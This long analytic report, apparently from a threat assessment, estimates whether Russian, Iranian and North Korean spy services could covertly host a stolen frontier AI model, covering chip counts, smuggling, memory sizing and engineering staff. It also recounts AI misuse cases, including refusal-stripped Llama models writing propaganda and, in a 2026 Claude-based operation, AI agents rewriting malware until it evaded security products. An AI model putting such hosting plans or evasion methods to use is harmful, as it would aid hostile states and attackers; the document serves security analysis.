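The best direct evidence concerns the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow institute founded by the nationalist thinker Alexander Dugin. The US government sanctioned it in December 2024. According to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the centre built a server to run generative AI tools because foreign hosting companies would have blocked its activities. The GRU gave the centre and a network of helpers in the United States money to build and maintain the server, keep at least 100 fake news websites running, and pay part of the rent on the apartment that housed the server.

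The Washington Post had described much the same arrangement in October 2024, based on more than 150 documents from a European intelligence service. According to the documents, Yury Khoroshenky, an officer of Unit 29155, paid John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who lives in Moscow and runs fake American news sites. Dougan's sites began losing access to Western AI systems in the spring of 2024, and he pressed the centre's director to fund a powerful server of his own, which began running that summer. Dougan denied any connection with the GRU and said the documents must be forgeries. The Treasury may have relied on some of the same documents, so the two accounts are not necessarily independent.

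Accounts differ on where the server stood, but it was probably in Russia, because the FBI could have seized a server in an American apartment. The Treasury gave no address, but said the GRU's money to the centre and its American helpers went partly on rent, which could mean an apartment in the United States. The Post's documents suggest Moscow, where Dougan lived and had the bank account that Khoroshenky paid into. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a study by an American security company, traces several of Dougan's projects to an internet address in Russia. One of them, darkpulsar.ai, had a login page in March 2025 for Open WebUI, a program for chatting with self-hosted models. The address shows only where the website was hosted, and the model could have run on a machine elsewhere.

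Recorded Future calls Dougan's network CopyCop and thinks the network writes its articles with one of two versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. Both versions have about 8 billion parameters and were altered to remove refusals. The evidence that the network runs its own model is fairly good. In an interview with French television, Dougan showed a script that calls Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own hardware, and he had earlier told a Moscow round table about an "uncensored" Llama. The evidence for these two versions is weaker. An article on one of the network's sites contained text from the model giving its knowledge cutoff as January 2023, close to Meta's date for its 8-billion-parameter model, and these are the two most popular uncensored versions on the download sites.

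At two bytes per parameter, such a model takes up 16 GB and fits on one high-end gaming card. Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* puts the network's output at thousands of stories a day. Five thousand stories of 1,000 tokens each come to about 58 tokens a second, which one card can generate if it processes several stories at once. Even if Recorded Future misidentified the model and the network used a 70-billion-parameter version, two 80 GB accelerators would have been enough. The frontier model assumed earlier has three trillion parameters, 375 times as many as the smaller Llama.

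The apartment also suggests a small machine. An eight-accelerator server draws ten kilowatts, which would strain the wiring of most apartments, and neighbours would soon complain about the noise of its fans.

The network's engineering was poor. It published some articles with the model's notes to its operators still in them, including a note that the source text was unclear. Recorded Future suggests that removing the model's refusals made it worse at following instructions. That may be part of the cause, but small models make such mistakes anyway, and a few lines of code would have caught the worst of them before publication. The GRU paid for a working AI server, but the people it paid don't look capable of getting an undocumented frontier model to run.

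### Using other people's models

Unit 26165's hackers appear to have used a language model in an attack without hosting the model themselves. On 17 July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware it called LAMEHUG in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025). The malware reached government offices as an email attachment. When a victim opened it, the program sent written instructions to a language model, received Windows commands in reply and ran them. The commands gathered details of the computer and copied documents, which the program sent to the attackers.

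CERT-UA's notice, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), identifies the model as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The malware reached it through Hugging Face's public service. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that the attackers probably used stolen access keys. Google's analysts had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

Unit 26165 was probably behind the attack. CERT-UA links it to APT28 with "moderate confidence" in the Ukrainian government's English notice, SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025). Google's analysts leave out that caveat. The notice says only that Russian special services control APT28, while Western authorities identify the group as Unit 26165.

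The Qwen model has 32 billion parameters, which take up 64 GB at two bytes each, so it fits on one 80 GB accelerator. One accelerator can easily handle a few short requests per victim, so the attack isn't evidence either way about whether the GRU has a cluster. Even with its own cluster, the GRU could have reason to use Hugging Face, because malware has to call a server that the victim's computer can reach. A request to Hugging Face looks normal on many office networks, while a request to a GRU machine would give investigators an address to trace.

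A 2026 case is more informative about the SVR, because the hackers depended on a frontier model. In September 2026, Anthropic reported an espionage operation, which it labelled GTG-20006, that used its Claude models. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, an operator with the handle "JackPoterz" attacked more than 20 government and defence organisations in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the operator's malware and, if so, rewrote and rebuilt it until it evaded them. The operator also stole the full development kit for a drone's vision system and spent days working out its design.

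Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic found the operator's behaviour matched that of Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to the SVR. This match is not proof, and the operator could have been a contractor. But if this was the SVR, its hackers did secret work on an American company's computers, where the company could read their requests and cut them off, as it eventually did. A free Chinese model on a private server would have kept the work secret. Either they had no such server or they thought Claude was so much better that it was worth the risk.

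Others also relied on foreign services. The Record describes a Ukrainian report in which researchers found Russian hackers increasingly using ChatGPT and Gemini for reconnaissance and for writing and debugging malware. Civilian officials appear to use Western models too. In December 2025, according to the Jamestown Foundation, the technology entrepreneur Igor Ashmanov warned President Putin's human rights council that officials who used them for daily tasks would leak state secrets. Ashmanov campaigns for Russian-made AI, so he has a reason to exaggerate, but his warning suggests that the state had not given its staff an equally good alternative.

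### Laboratories that could host for them

A spy service would not need its own hardware if it could use a state laboratory's. The most obvious candidate is MSU-270, a supercomputer that Moscow State University launched in 2024 solely for AI work. Katerina Tikhonova, Putin's daughter, heads the institute that controls it. *"Sovereign" AI on Chinese Chips*, by T-invariant, an independent outlet that covers Russian science, reports that only a small circle of insiders may use the machine. Staff at the computing centre whose specialists built the university's first three supercomputers learned of the launch from the news.

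The university got its chips through the grey market. The purchasing documents list every part under an invented brand, SOLAR PEAK, but T-invariant compared the specifications of the cables, modules and other parts with those of real products and concluded that they were Nvidia's, bought through a Chinese company. T-invariant does not say how many accelerators the machine has. It probably has at least a hundred, which would be enough for two small teams, but that is only a guess based on its role as the country's flagship academic AI machine.

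Some evidence links the university's supercomputer, MSU-270, to the security services, but only to the FSB, the domestic service. T-invariant's *"Sovereign" Means Military* cites a supercomputing specialist who said that the FSB's cryptography institute was to get its own supercomputer, until sanctions raised prices and left enough money for only the university's machine. Someone at a Russian supercomputing firm suggested that the FSB's cryptographers might now be using MSU-270, which would explain the secrecy. Both sources are anonymous, and the second was speculating. Tikhonova has said that the priorities for Russian AI are drones and the oil and gas industry.

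Another anonymous source told T-invariant that the military has its own computing at the Era technopolis and "on the embankment", which probably means the Defence Ministry's headquarters on Frunzenskaya Embankment in Moscow. The U.S. Treasury Department's April 2021 notice, *Treasury Sanctions Russia with Sweeping New Sanctions Authority*, named Era as one of six organisations supporting the intelligence services.

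| Organisation | What it is | Whom it supported, according to the Treasury |
|---|---|---|
| ERA Technopolis | Defence Ministry research centre and technology park | GRU |
| SVA | State research institute for information security | SVR |
| Pasit | IT company | SVR |
| Neobit | IT security firm in St Petersburg | FSB, GRU and SVR |
| Advanced System Technology (AST) | IT security firm | FSB, GRU and SVR |
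| Positive Technologies | IT security firm | Government clients including the FSB; its conventions were recruiting events for the FSB and GRU |

Era looks like the GRU's best option. The Defence Ministry funds and runs it, and according to the Treasury it houses GRU units that carry out cyber attacks and information operations. A model there would be close to its users and on military premises. The SVR has nothing comparable on the list. SVA is at least a state body that already does secret work for the SVR. Pasit is a company, so secrets could leak from it in more ways.

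In its notice, issued more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, the Treasury described research and technical help for hacking but did not mention hardware. Some, all or none of the six may have bought accelerators since then.

Contractors have also suffered leaks. The Hill's *Leaked documents offer fascinating insights into Russian cyber warfare* summarises more than 5,000 pages from NTC Vulkan, a Moscow company that allegedly helped the intelligence agencies spread disinformation and train staff to disrupt rail, air and sea control systems. The leak included contracts, financial records and internal emails. It might make a Russian intelligence service hesitate to leave a stolen American model with a similar contractor.

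### Why drone chips are poor evidence

Russia's most visible military AI is in its drones, but it is little help in judging who could host a frontier model. The V2U reconnaissance drone, for example, carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots. Jamestown Foundation reports that the drone uses it to navigate without satellites and to coordinate with other drones.

According to T-invariant, engineers train an image-recognition network for this kind of navigation on a large computer, a job for which MSU-270 would be well suited. They then load the trained network onto the drone with a detailed satellite picture of the route. In flight, the network compares the camera's view with the picture to locate the drone. This needs no radio link, so jamming doesn't affect it.

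Such networks are tiny compared with a language model. The largest Jetson Orin modules have 64 GB of memory, so it would take 24 of them just to hold the assumed frontier model at half a byte per parameter. They would still answer very slowly, because the modules have no fast links to one another. Being able to buy thousands of Jetsons doesn't help a factory get a rack of H200s.

T-invariant argues that Russia can do well in military AI because drones, logistics and code-breaking don't need enormous clusters. This is convincing for drones, but it doesn't show that the armed forces have the hardware for large language models. The V2U drone does show that smuggled Nvidia products reach weapons makers, which suggests that buyers might be able to get larger chips too.

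### What one large machine could do

The Delta Sprut XL, the Russian-made server with room for twenty Nvidia H200s, is about the right size for a spy service because its 2,820 GB of memory can hold a compressed version of the assumed frontier model.

How many people could use one Sprut XL at once depends on the memory left after loading the weights. If the host sets aside 70 per cent of the total for weights and conversations, as Sber does in its GigaChat example, it has 1,974 GB. The compressed weights take 1,500 GB. The remaining 474 GB would hold 67 conversations of 100,000 tokens each, at the 7 GB per conversation assumed earlier. That is enough for a team of fifty analysts, or for a hacking unit to run 67 agents on different targets. One machine could therefore support a sizeable espionage campaign, but not the thousand agents that fifty staff might want to run.

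Serving programs usually divide each layer of a model evenly among two, four, eight or sixteen chips, so twenty is an awkward number. If the engineers used only sixteen, the same calculation would leave 79 GB, enough for eleven conversations. It would be better to cut the model into five consecutive stages and spread each stage over four chips. The common serving programs can do this, but the engineers would have to set it up and tune it for a design they had never seen.

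A host that wanted to avoid the loss of quality by keeping one byte per parameter would need two twenty-chip machines. At the smuggler's price assumed earlier, twenty chips cost $1.5 million and forty cost $3 million. The GRU and the SVR could surely afford either. Each machine would draw about 12 to 14 kilowatts, plus cooling, so it belongs in a server room rather than an apartment.

No buyer of a Sprut XL is publicly known. Delta's founder, Andrey Chernyshev, has said that "for now, we are on foreign chips", so a customer still depends on the shrinking grey market. Intelligence services have an advantage there, because they already run front companies and can pay in cash or through third countries. If Nvidia's chips became impossible to get, Chinese ones would suffice. An engineer told T-invariant that running existing models on Chinese chips is quite feasible, though creating new models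 is much harder.

### Engineers, repairs and borrowed clusters

The services train many hackers but apparently few people who know how to run large models. The Insider's *The GRU's Hogwarts* draws on more than 2,000 internal documents from Bauman Moscow State Technical University, where a secret faculty called Department 4 prepares students for the GRU. In 2024 the department was training 429 future contract officers and 1,563 reservists across 14 specialities. In one 144-hour course, each student finishes by writing a piece of malware, and in another, students make a video with hidden propaganda. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report*, which analyses the same leak, says graduates have gone on to Units 26165 and 74455.

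None of the courses that The Insider describes teaches students to serve a model across many chips. The documents date from 2022 to 2024, so the curriculum may have changed. The GRU could also recruit from outside Department 4, because Bauman is one of Russia's best technical universities and has a strong computer science programme elsewhere. Moscow State University's new AI faculty is another source, but a small one, which offered 36 undergraduate and 36 master's places for its first intake in 2026.

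Keeping a stolen model running would take fewer engineers than setting it up, but it would still need some because accelerators fail. A machine with exactly enough memory for the model can't run it after losing a chip. Lomonosov-2, the older supercomputer that most of Moscow State University's scientists have to use, breaks down often, according to T-invariant's sources. If the country's leading university can't keep such a machine running reliably, a spy service with less experience might struggle too, although it could give a single server far more money and attention.

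Borrowing a few of Sber's servers and the engineers who maintain them would solve most of these problems, but the GRU would then depend on a bank that reports to the Kremlin through its own channels. The FSB also has access to Russian companies, and neither the GRU nor the SVR is likely to want a rival monitoring its work.

The simplest compromise is for the spy services to borrow engineers from companies but keep the machine themselves. A few people from Sber or Yandex could set up the model at Era, write the missing software, train two or three officers to maintain it, and leave under a secrecy agreement. The GRU could do this more easily than the SVR, because Era already brings GRU officers together with people from Russian technology companies. The SVR would probably have to build a similar arrangement around SVA or on its own premises.

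Both services could also rent accelerators abroad through a front company, which would avoid smuggling. They already use hijacked routers and stolen access keys in attacks. But a cloud provider can suspend an account without warning, and the provider's government can demand a copy of the data on its disks. A service that had stolen one model and might never be able to steal another would be safer running it on its own machine, on its own premises.

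## What can Iran's Revolutionary Guards and universities run after the 2026 war?

Iran appears to have far fewer accelerators than Russia, and air strikes in the spring of 2026 probably destroyed some of them. The surviving accelerators could very probably run an open-weight model of about 200 billion parameters. Even compressed, the three-trillion-parameter frontier model assumed earlier would need about sixteen Nvidia H200s. One university in Tehran rents out H200s but does not publish how many it owns, so it is unclear whether any single site in Iran has sixteen. If none does, the Revolutionary Guards could probably buy them.

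### The Guards and the universities that work for them

The IRGC has hackers in its Cyber-Electronic Command and its Intelligence Organization, and it pays contractors for some of the work. The Hoover Institution's *Iran's S&T Ecosystem* (2025), a guide for American universities that work with Iranian researchers, describes the Intelligence Organization as a well-funded service that runs covert missions abroad and competes with the civilian Ministry of Intelligence. As with the GRU and the SVR, there is little public evidence about these units' own computers. The best-documented use of AI by Iranian hackers is their use of commercial chatbots, which doesn't require AI hardware of their own.

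Iran's armed forces and security services also have twenty universities and training institutions. Imam Hossein University educates IRGC personnel and does research on missiles and cyber warfare. Malek Ashtar University of Technology belongs to the defence ministry, and its president is often a senior officer. Recorded Future's *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025) notes that Imam Hossein hosted an AI conference in January 2025, and that each branch of the IRGC has its own research organisation, which is probably working AI into its weapons. This is weak evidence of interest, and there is no evidence here of a computing cluster. Either university could still house one discreetly, because staff and students go through strict background checks.

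The civilian universities have more talent and nearly all the publicly documented computing. According to the Hoover Institution, the armed forces place military projects inside civilian laboratories partly to draw on that talent. Sharif University of Technology, often called Iran's MIT, is under EU, British and Japanese sanctions for its part in military and missile projects. Amir Rashidi, an Iranian digital rights specialist, told the New York Times that Sharif probably had a dual-use role, but that "in a country like Iran, everything has a dual-use function" (*Iranians condemn strike on a top university*, in The Boston Globe).

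| Institution | Controlled by | Known AI work or computing | Known strikes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRGC cyber and intelligence units | IRGC | No known cluster | Unclear |
| Imam Hossein University | IRGC | Cyber warfare research, AI conference | Israel acknowledged hitting it |
| Malek Ashtar University | Defence ministry | Missile and drone research | Unclear |
| Sharif University | Science ministry | National AI platform, Persian language models | Computing centre hit on 6 April |
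| Amirkabir University | Science ministry | Simorgh supercomputer, H200s for hire | Unclear |
| Isfahan University of Technology | Science ministry | Sixteen Nvidia V100s | Second attack on 29 March |

### The national platform before the war

Iran's biggest public AI project is a national platform, which the government wanted to keep working under sanctions and without the internet. Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, called in 2021 for Iran to become one of the top ten countries in AI. In December 2024 Hossein Afshin, the vice-president for science and technology, promised a prototype within six months and the country's first GPU data centre by 2025. Data Center Dynamics' *Iran plans GPU data center to host national AI system* said it was unclear which GPUs a country under US sanctions could use.

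Afshin unveiled the prototype on 15 March 2025. Nearly 100 researchers had worked on it, with Sharif as the main partner. Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025) lists its layers from the bottom up: GPUs, language models and models that also handle images or sound, agents, and industry-specific applications. Officials planned to test it in the first half of 2025, then admit experts and selected companies, open a public trial in September, and release the final version in March 2026.

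Sharif's representative, Hossein Asadi, told Iranian media that the team had used an open-source framework. Another official said the platform did not use foreign companies' online services, so it would keep working if the internet connection were cut. Neither remark shows which models the platform used. They could have been Iranian models or, just as easily, foreign open-weight models running on Iranian machines. Part AI, an Iranian developer that works with Amirkabir, has published Persian versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, so at least some Iranian engineers build on foreign weights, as Yandex does.

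Iran's planned "GPU farms" fell behind schedule. In February 2025 an assistant to Afshin promised three by June: one in Tehran, one on Kish Island for the oil industry, and one in the other provinces. The first would open at a university in May, according to ANA's *Iran to Launch 3 GPU Farms to Develop AI* (2025). Israel attacked Iran in June. ANA also reported that in August Afshin was still promising a farm, now for the autumn. Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* quotes him as saying that the equipment had been bought but that "the country's circumstances" might cause a slight delay.

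If Afshin is right, his office had paid for some GPUs by then. According to CISTC (2025), a government office for scientific cooperation, he told members of parliament that much of his office's budget for the Iranian year ending in March 2025 had been spent on GPUs. He also said that twelve universities and nearly twenty companies were already connected to the platform. He did not say how many GPUs the money had bought.

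In October 2025, when the national farm should just have opened, Amirkabir University of Technology's *The High Performance Computing Research Center (HPCRC)* (2025) described the university's own centre as the only public provider of H200s in the country. If that was true, the national farm was late, was closed to the public, used less powerful chips, or stood at Amirkabir itself. Any of these would make it a smaller addition to Iran's computing than the announcements suggested.

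### What the strike on Sharif destroyed

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, a few weeks before the platform's planned release. In the early hours of 6 April, a strike hit Sharif's computing centre. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) describes the building as a data centre that supported the AI platform and other digital services. Nearby buildings were also hit. Ramezani's *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets* (2026) includes among the destroyed campus buildings the Shahid Rezaei Research Institute, which the US had sanctioned over alleged links to drone development.

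The university's president, Massoud Tajrishy, described the loss in stronger terms as the days passed. In a video on the morning of the strike, he mentioned only damage to a building. A day later he told reporters that the attackers had "destroyed the entire infrastructure" because they did not want Iran to achieve AI, according to Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran’s progress, AI learning*. He said the university had spent two years training models in Persian and served hundreds of companies. In an open letter to foreign university presidents, he wrote that the strike had destroyed servers and research data built up over decades (Sharif University of Technology, 2026).

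The government, by contrast, said that the core of the platform had survived. Both sides had reasons to misstate the damage, since Tajrishy was asking foreign universities to condemn the attack and the government wanted to look resilient during a war. Both accounts could also be right, because a platform's software and model weights are files, and with a dozen universities connected, copies may well have existed elsewhere. But the loss of decades of research data suggests that Sharif was careless about backups, which makes the government's claim a little harder to believe.

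For hosting a stolen model, the servers matter much more than the platform's software, because the thief would bring a better model. We don't know how many GPUs were in the building. Asadi ran Sharif's Rapid Processing Center, and officials had described the first GPU farm as a "fast processing farm" at a university, so the state's new GPUs may have been at Sharif. If they were, a single strike could have destroyed much of what the government had bought.

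In June 2026 the government planned to use private companies' capacity to rebuild, which suggests that the state did not have enough left of its own. Sputnik's *Iran Develops Indigenous AI Vulnerability Testing Platform With Persian Mythology Twist* (2026), from Russian state media, reported in August on Haftkhan, an Iranian platform that trains people to find weaknesses in language models. A small model on one gaming card would be enough for that, so the platform is little evidence of what hardware Iran has left. In October the new supreme leader called for greater use of AI in security, according to The National's *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security* (2026). Political demand for AI therefore continued after the war, but neither report gives a new count of accelerators.

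### The accelerators anyone can count

*The NHPCC*, an undated guide to Isfahan University of Technology's national computing centre, gives the firmest count, sixteen working Nvidia V100s, and names the defence industry among the fields the centre's software serves. The V100, launched in 2017, has 16 or 32 GB of memory and cannot calculate in the one-byte format, and Nvidia's newest software no longer supports it. The sixteen cards may no longer exist. Middle East Eye reports that a second attack damaged several of the university's buildings on 29 March 2026, but does not say whether the computing centre was among them.

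Other research centres have consumer cards. IPM, a research institute in Tehran, offers single GPUs by the hour in its price list, *Pricing For Commercial And Business Usage*. The best is an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020 with 24 GB of memory.

Amirkabir is the most promising site. Its computing centre built Simorgh, a supercomputer that opened in May 2021. HPCwire's *Iran Launches Simorgh Supercomputer* (2021) puts its speed at one petaflop (a thousand trillion operations a second) and its cost at about $4.5 million, and notes that at least some of the hardware was imported. Data Center Dynamics' *Iran launches its most powerful supercomputer built with black market tech* reports that it would also host private firms. Simorgh's speed is a poor guide to what it could do with a language model. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX H200 141GB 700W 8-GPU Board* lists more than 32 petaflops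 for a single server of eight H200s, but that figure is for one-byte arithmetic, which is much less precise than the kind supercomputer makers usually quote.

The H200s that Amirkabir rents out matter more than Simorgh, but it could have four of them or forty. The centre also claims 60 per cent of Iran's market for high-performance computing, which would be hard to sustain with one or two cards, but most of those customers may be using older machines. Al Jazeera and Ramezani do not name Amirkabir among the damaged campuses, but both count more than thirty and name only some of them.

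### What size of model would fit

The next table shows the largest model each kind of machine could hold at half a byte per parameter, with 70 per cent of the memory set aside for the model and its conversations, as in Sber's example. The conversations need part of that memory, so in practice the model would have to be somewhat smaller.

| Hardware | Evidence that Iran has it | Total memory | Largest model |
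|---|---|---|---|
| One H200 | Strong, as of October 2025 | 141 GB | 200 billion parameters |
| Eight RTX 3090s | Fair: the card is on a price list, the number is not | 192 GB | 270 billion |
| Sixteen V100s (32 GB version) | Strong before the strikes, doubtful since | 512 GB | 720 billion |
| Eight H200s | Plausible | 1,128 GB | 1.6 trillion |
| Sixteen H200s | Possible | 2,256 GB | 3.2 trillion |

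Two H200s would hold a compressed Qwen3-235B, the Chinese model behind Yandex's assistant, with room for a few long conversations. I expect Amirkabir has at least two.

Isfahan's sixteen V100s could in theory hold a compressed model the size of Sber's GigaChat 4, but it would run very slowly. Isfahan's guide describes their cluster's network as gigabit, which is thousands of times slower than the links inside a modern AI server. Engineers could split the model into stages and pass each token's data from one stage to the next. For 100,000 tokens of documents, that data comes to roughly 1.4 GB, which would take more than ten seconds to cross each link, and the old chips would take much longer to do the calculations.

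Eight H200s are too few for the assumed frontier model. Sixteen would hold it and leave room for eleven long conversations, as in the Russian server. An Iranian host would need at least that many to be useful to an intelligence unit, and there is no public proof that Iran has them. If current frontier models are half as large as assumed, one server of eight H200s would just about hold the weights but leave room for only five such conversations.

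As a last resort, a host could run the model from ordinary server memory. Isfahan's guide lists nineteen newer servers with a terabyte of memory each, and two of them could hold the compressed weights. But the model would take about ten minutes to write a long answer and could take hours to read a book-length file.

### Buying sixteen chips

Iranian buyers pay about three times the world price for GPUs on the grey market, according to The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips*. Assuming an eight-chip H200 server costs $300,000 elsewhere, two would cost an Iranian host $1.8 million, less than half the cost of Simorgh. The IRGC, which has interests in oil, construction and telecommunications, could easily afford them.

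Most of Iran's national AI budget appears to be loans. The National puts the money set aside at $115 million, after early talk of $20 billion. Recorded Future divides what must be the same sum into $15.6 million for projects at universities and private research centres and $100 million in loans. The $15.6 million alone would buy seventeen servers at the inflated price. A small host needs only a small batch of older chips, which Mohammed Soliman, a technology analyst at the Middle East Institute, told The National that Iran could smuggle. He also said Iran would never match the Gulf states, which buy the newest chips directly, and he is surely right about that.

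In June 2026 US authorities arrested Jamshid Ghomi, who ran a networking company in Tehran. The US Department of Justice's *CEO of Iran Tech Company Arrested on Federal Charge* (2026) alleges that he had more than 250 tonnes of networking equipment smuggled into Iran between 2014 and 2018, through freight forwarders and intermediaries in Dubai. His company allegedly also supplied the defence ministry and Iran Computer Industries. The complaint concerns networking and encryption gear, not AI chips, but two H200 servers together weigh about a quarter of a tonne, and someone who could hide American equipment inside larger shipments could presumably have hidden those too.

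The war may have made the Dubai route riskier, but buyers would have alternatives. An EU report summarised by Iran International also mentions China, Turkey and India as sources of hardware for Iran's AI work.

Iran can also benefit from accelerators it doesn't own. *Nvidia chips linked to Iranian satellite intelligence targeting US forces* (Israel National News, 3 December 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Chinese AI technology running on Nvidia chips had helped Iran identify American military targets. Nvidia says it complied with export rules. The chips were presumably in China, in which case Iran got the results without hosting anything. This would be less attractive for a stolen model, because the IRGC would have to give the weights to a foreign company that could copy them, and it would then depend on that company's goodwill.

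### Engineers, electricity and a place to put it

Iran may be shorter of skilled engineers than of chips. It has good AI researchers, and Recorded Future finds that other academics cite their papers more often than Russian researchers' papers. But Iran has published nothing comparable to Russia's GigaChat. Alireza Karami, an Iranian specialist in industrial AI, told The National that the country's models were impressive but small. An engineer who has only fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama on one card has not had to split a model across two servers, write support for an unknown model design, or find out why one chip in sixteen returns wrong numbers. Amirkabir's staff, who have run shared machines for more than two decades, are probably the closest to having those skills.

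Many of Iran's best people leave. According to the Hoover Institution, only half of the country's graduates are employed, so many students consider emigrating. The National reports a growing exodus of young AI specialists. The war made matters worse. Ramezani writes that the strikes killed some scientists, including people with alleged links to defence programmes, and that graduate students were locked out of their laboratories.

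Iran also loses skilled people for political reasons. After the strike on Sharif University, the IRGC-linked news agency Fars accused Ali Sharifi Zarchi, a prominent former professor there who had become a dissident, of leaking the computing centre's coordinates. Fars offered no evidence, and Sharifi Zarchi replied that the centre was marked on Google Maps. The IRGC could probably still find enough engineers, since a host might need only a dozen and nearly 100 researchers worked on the national platform. But it would have to choose people it trusted, which would exclude some of the ablest.

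Iran's electricity shortages are a national problem but would be only a small obstacle to running a stolen model. Soliman points to the country's ageing grid and frequent power cuts, and Iran International has reported that Iran faces the winter after the war with a third of its gas capacity lost. Most of its power stations burn gas. But two H200 servers draw only about 20 kW plus cooling, which a diesel generator behind an office building could supply. Frequent cuts would still cause some trouble, because sudden power loss damages hardware that is hard to replace.

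Internet blackouts would hurt a host less than they hurt students and companies, because the model could run on a closed network once the engineers had the weights and the serving software. The engineers would need the internet most in the first weeks, to look up errors and download missing programs. The IRGC could give its own people a connection during that time, even if everyone else was cut off.

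Private data centres offer space away from the campuses. Afranet, an IT company, opened a two-megawatt data centre in Tehran in 2016 at a cost of nearly $13 million, according to CircleID's *Iran Launches Its First Private Cloud Data Center* (2016). The two servers would use about 1 per cent of its power. Asiatech, another provider, sells cloud servers through Cloud.ir, which BTW Media's *Cloud Asre Dadeha Asiatech sells hosted capacity* describes as a working service. These companies have racks, cooling and technicians, but may not have modern accelerators.

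After the spring of 2026, the IRGC would have good reason not to keep its only copy of a stolen model in a well-known university building. The installation would fit in one or two cabinets, so it could stand in a rented room under a company's name. The IRGC would then be the host, and Amirkabir might supply the engineers and perhaps the chips.

### The Mabna Institute

A long-running US case shows how stolen material can pass between the IRGC and the universities. In March 2018, US prosecutors charged nine Iranians with hacking universities for the IRGC through a company called the Mabna Institute (US Department of Justice, *Nine Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign*). On 18 August 2026, they unsealed a wider indictment of seventeen defendants, including the original nine. None of the charges has been proved in court.

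According to the US Department of Justice's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026), two of the defendants founded the company in about 2013 to help Iranian universities and research organisations get access to foreign scientific collections. Its hackers targeted the accounts of more than 100,000 professors, often with deceptive emails, and broke into about 8,000 of those accounts at 322 universities. They copied about 31.5 terabytes of journals, theses, books and other material, roughly ten times the size of the assumed frontier model's weights.

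The IRGC was a client, but the indictment alleges that the hackers also sold what they had stolen. One website, Megapaper, sold copies of academic works to customers in Iran, including public universities. Another, Gigapaper, sold access to professors' stolen accounts, which let customers search foreign university libraries directly. A single theft could therefore supply the IRGC, universities and other paying customers.

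A contractor who stole a model for the IRGC might also be tempted to sell it privately. Selling access, as Gigapaper did, would suit a model better than selling copies, as Megapaper did. Few Iranian customers could run the weights themselves, but many could pay to send questions to a machine that held them. The seller would keep the file and could sell access repeatedly.

The comparison has limits. Anyone with a laptop can use a stolen article, and the IRGC loses nothing when a student reads it. A frontier model would be far more valuable to the Guards if nobody else had it, and sixteen accelerators could not serve many outside paying customers and an intelligence unit at the same time. Tricking professors into giving up their passwords is also much easier than taking a large, closely guarded file from an AI company, so the case is poor evidence that Iran could steal a model itself. It is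 more useful for judging what might happen to a copy that Iran got some other way, because the universities were customers from the start and the contractor already knew how to reach them.

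## What could North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau run?

The RGB's hackers already run small open-weight models on their own servers. A stolen frontier model would need hardware that nobody has publicly documented in North Korea. The largest accelerator on record there is a 2016 chip with 16 GB of memory. The bureau could easily pay for newer chips with stolen cryptocurrency, and could smuggle them in from China or rent them abroad under a false name. Finding engineers who can run one model across several machines would probably be harder.

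### One bureau, several hacking groups

North Korea formed the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB) in 2009 from the army's Reconnaissance Bureau and two ruling-party offices that handled infiltration and overseas intelligence. *The Reconnaissance General Bureau* (Collins, 2026) describes an agency that combines espionage, sabotage, assassination and hacking, mainly against South Korea. The RGB formally belongs to the army, as Unit 586, but reports directly to the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, which should help it get scarce equipment.

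North Korea appears to have renamed the bureau in 2025, though many foreign writers still use the old name. In mid-September Pak Jong Chon, a senior military official in the ruling party, mentioned a "Reconnaissance Information General Bureau" in a public statement. South Korea's unification ministry presumed that the North had expanded the RGB's intelligence work, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea presumed to expand spy agency by bolstering intelligence capability* (2025). The details are less certain because they come from anonymous sources inside the country. According to one, quoted in Daily NK's *North Korea elevates intelligence capabilities with new unified spy agency* (2025), the final decision came in late June, and the bureau now analyses satellite images and intercepted signals in addition to spying and hacking. This work needs some computing, so the RGB may have gained a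 proper server room, but that is a guess.

*Assessed Cyber Structure and Alignments of North Korea in 2023*, by Barnhart, Larsen and colleagues (2023) at the American security company Mandiant, assigns most of North Korea's known hacking groups to the Reconnaissance General Bureau.

| Group | Main work | Probably controlled by |
|---|---|---|
| Kimsuky (APT43) | Political and nuclear intelligence | RGB |
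| Andariel | Military and weapons technology | RGB |
| TEMP.Hermit, often called Lazarus | Spying on governments, defence and telecoms | RGB |
| APT38 and its offshoots | Theft from banks and cryptocurrency firms | RGB |
| APT37 | Spying on defectors and governments | Ministry of State Security |
| IT workers under false identities | Earning money in foreign jobs | Mainly the party's Munitions Industry Department |

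The boundaries between these groups have blurred since 2020. Barnhart and colleagues found the groups sharing tools and servers, and believe some operators may work in the same place or even use the same computers. A single AI installation could therefore serve several groups without much reorganisation.

### Research Center 227

*N. Korea ramps up cyber offensive* (Daily NK, 12 March 2025) reported that Kim had ordered the RGB to set up a new hacking laboratory called Research Center 227. Daily NK, a Seoul-based outlet with informants inside North Korea, cited an anonymous source who said that the order came in late February and that work on the centre began on 9 March, in a different district of Pyongyang from the RGB's headquarters. The centre would recruit about 90 computer specialists to develop ways of defeating network security, stealing information with AI, robbing financial institutions,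 and collecting and analysing information automatically. They would write programs for hackers abroad rather than carry out attacks themselves.

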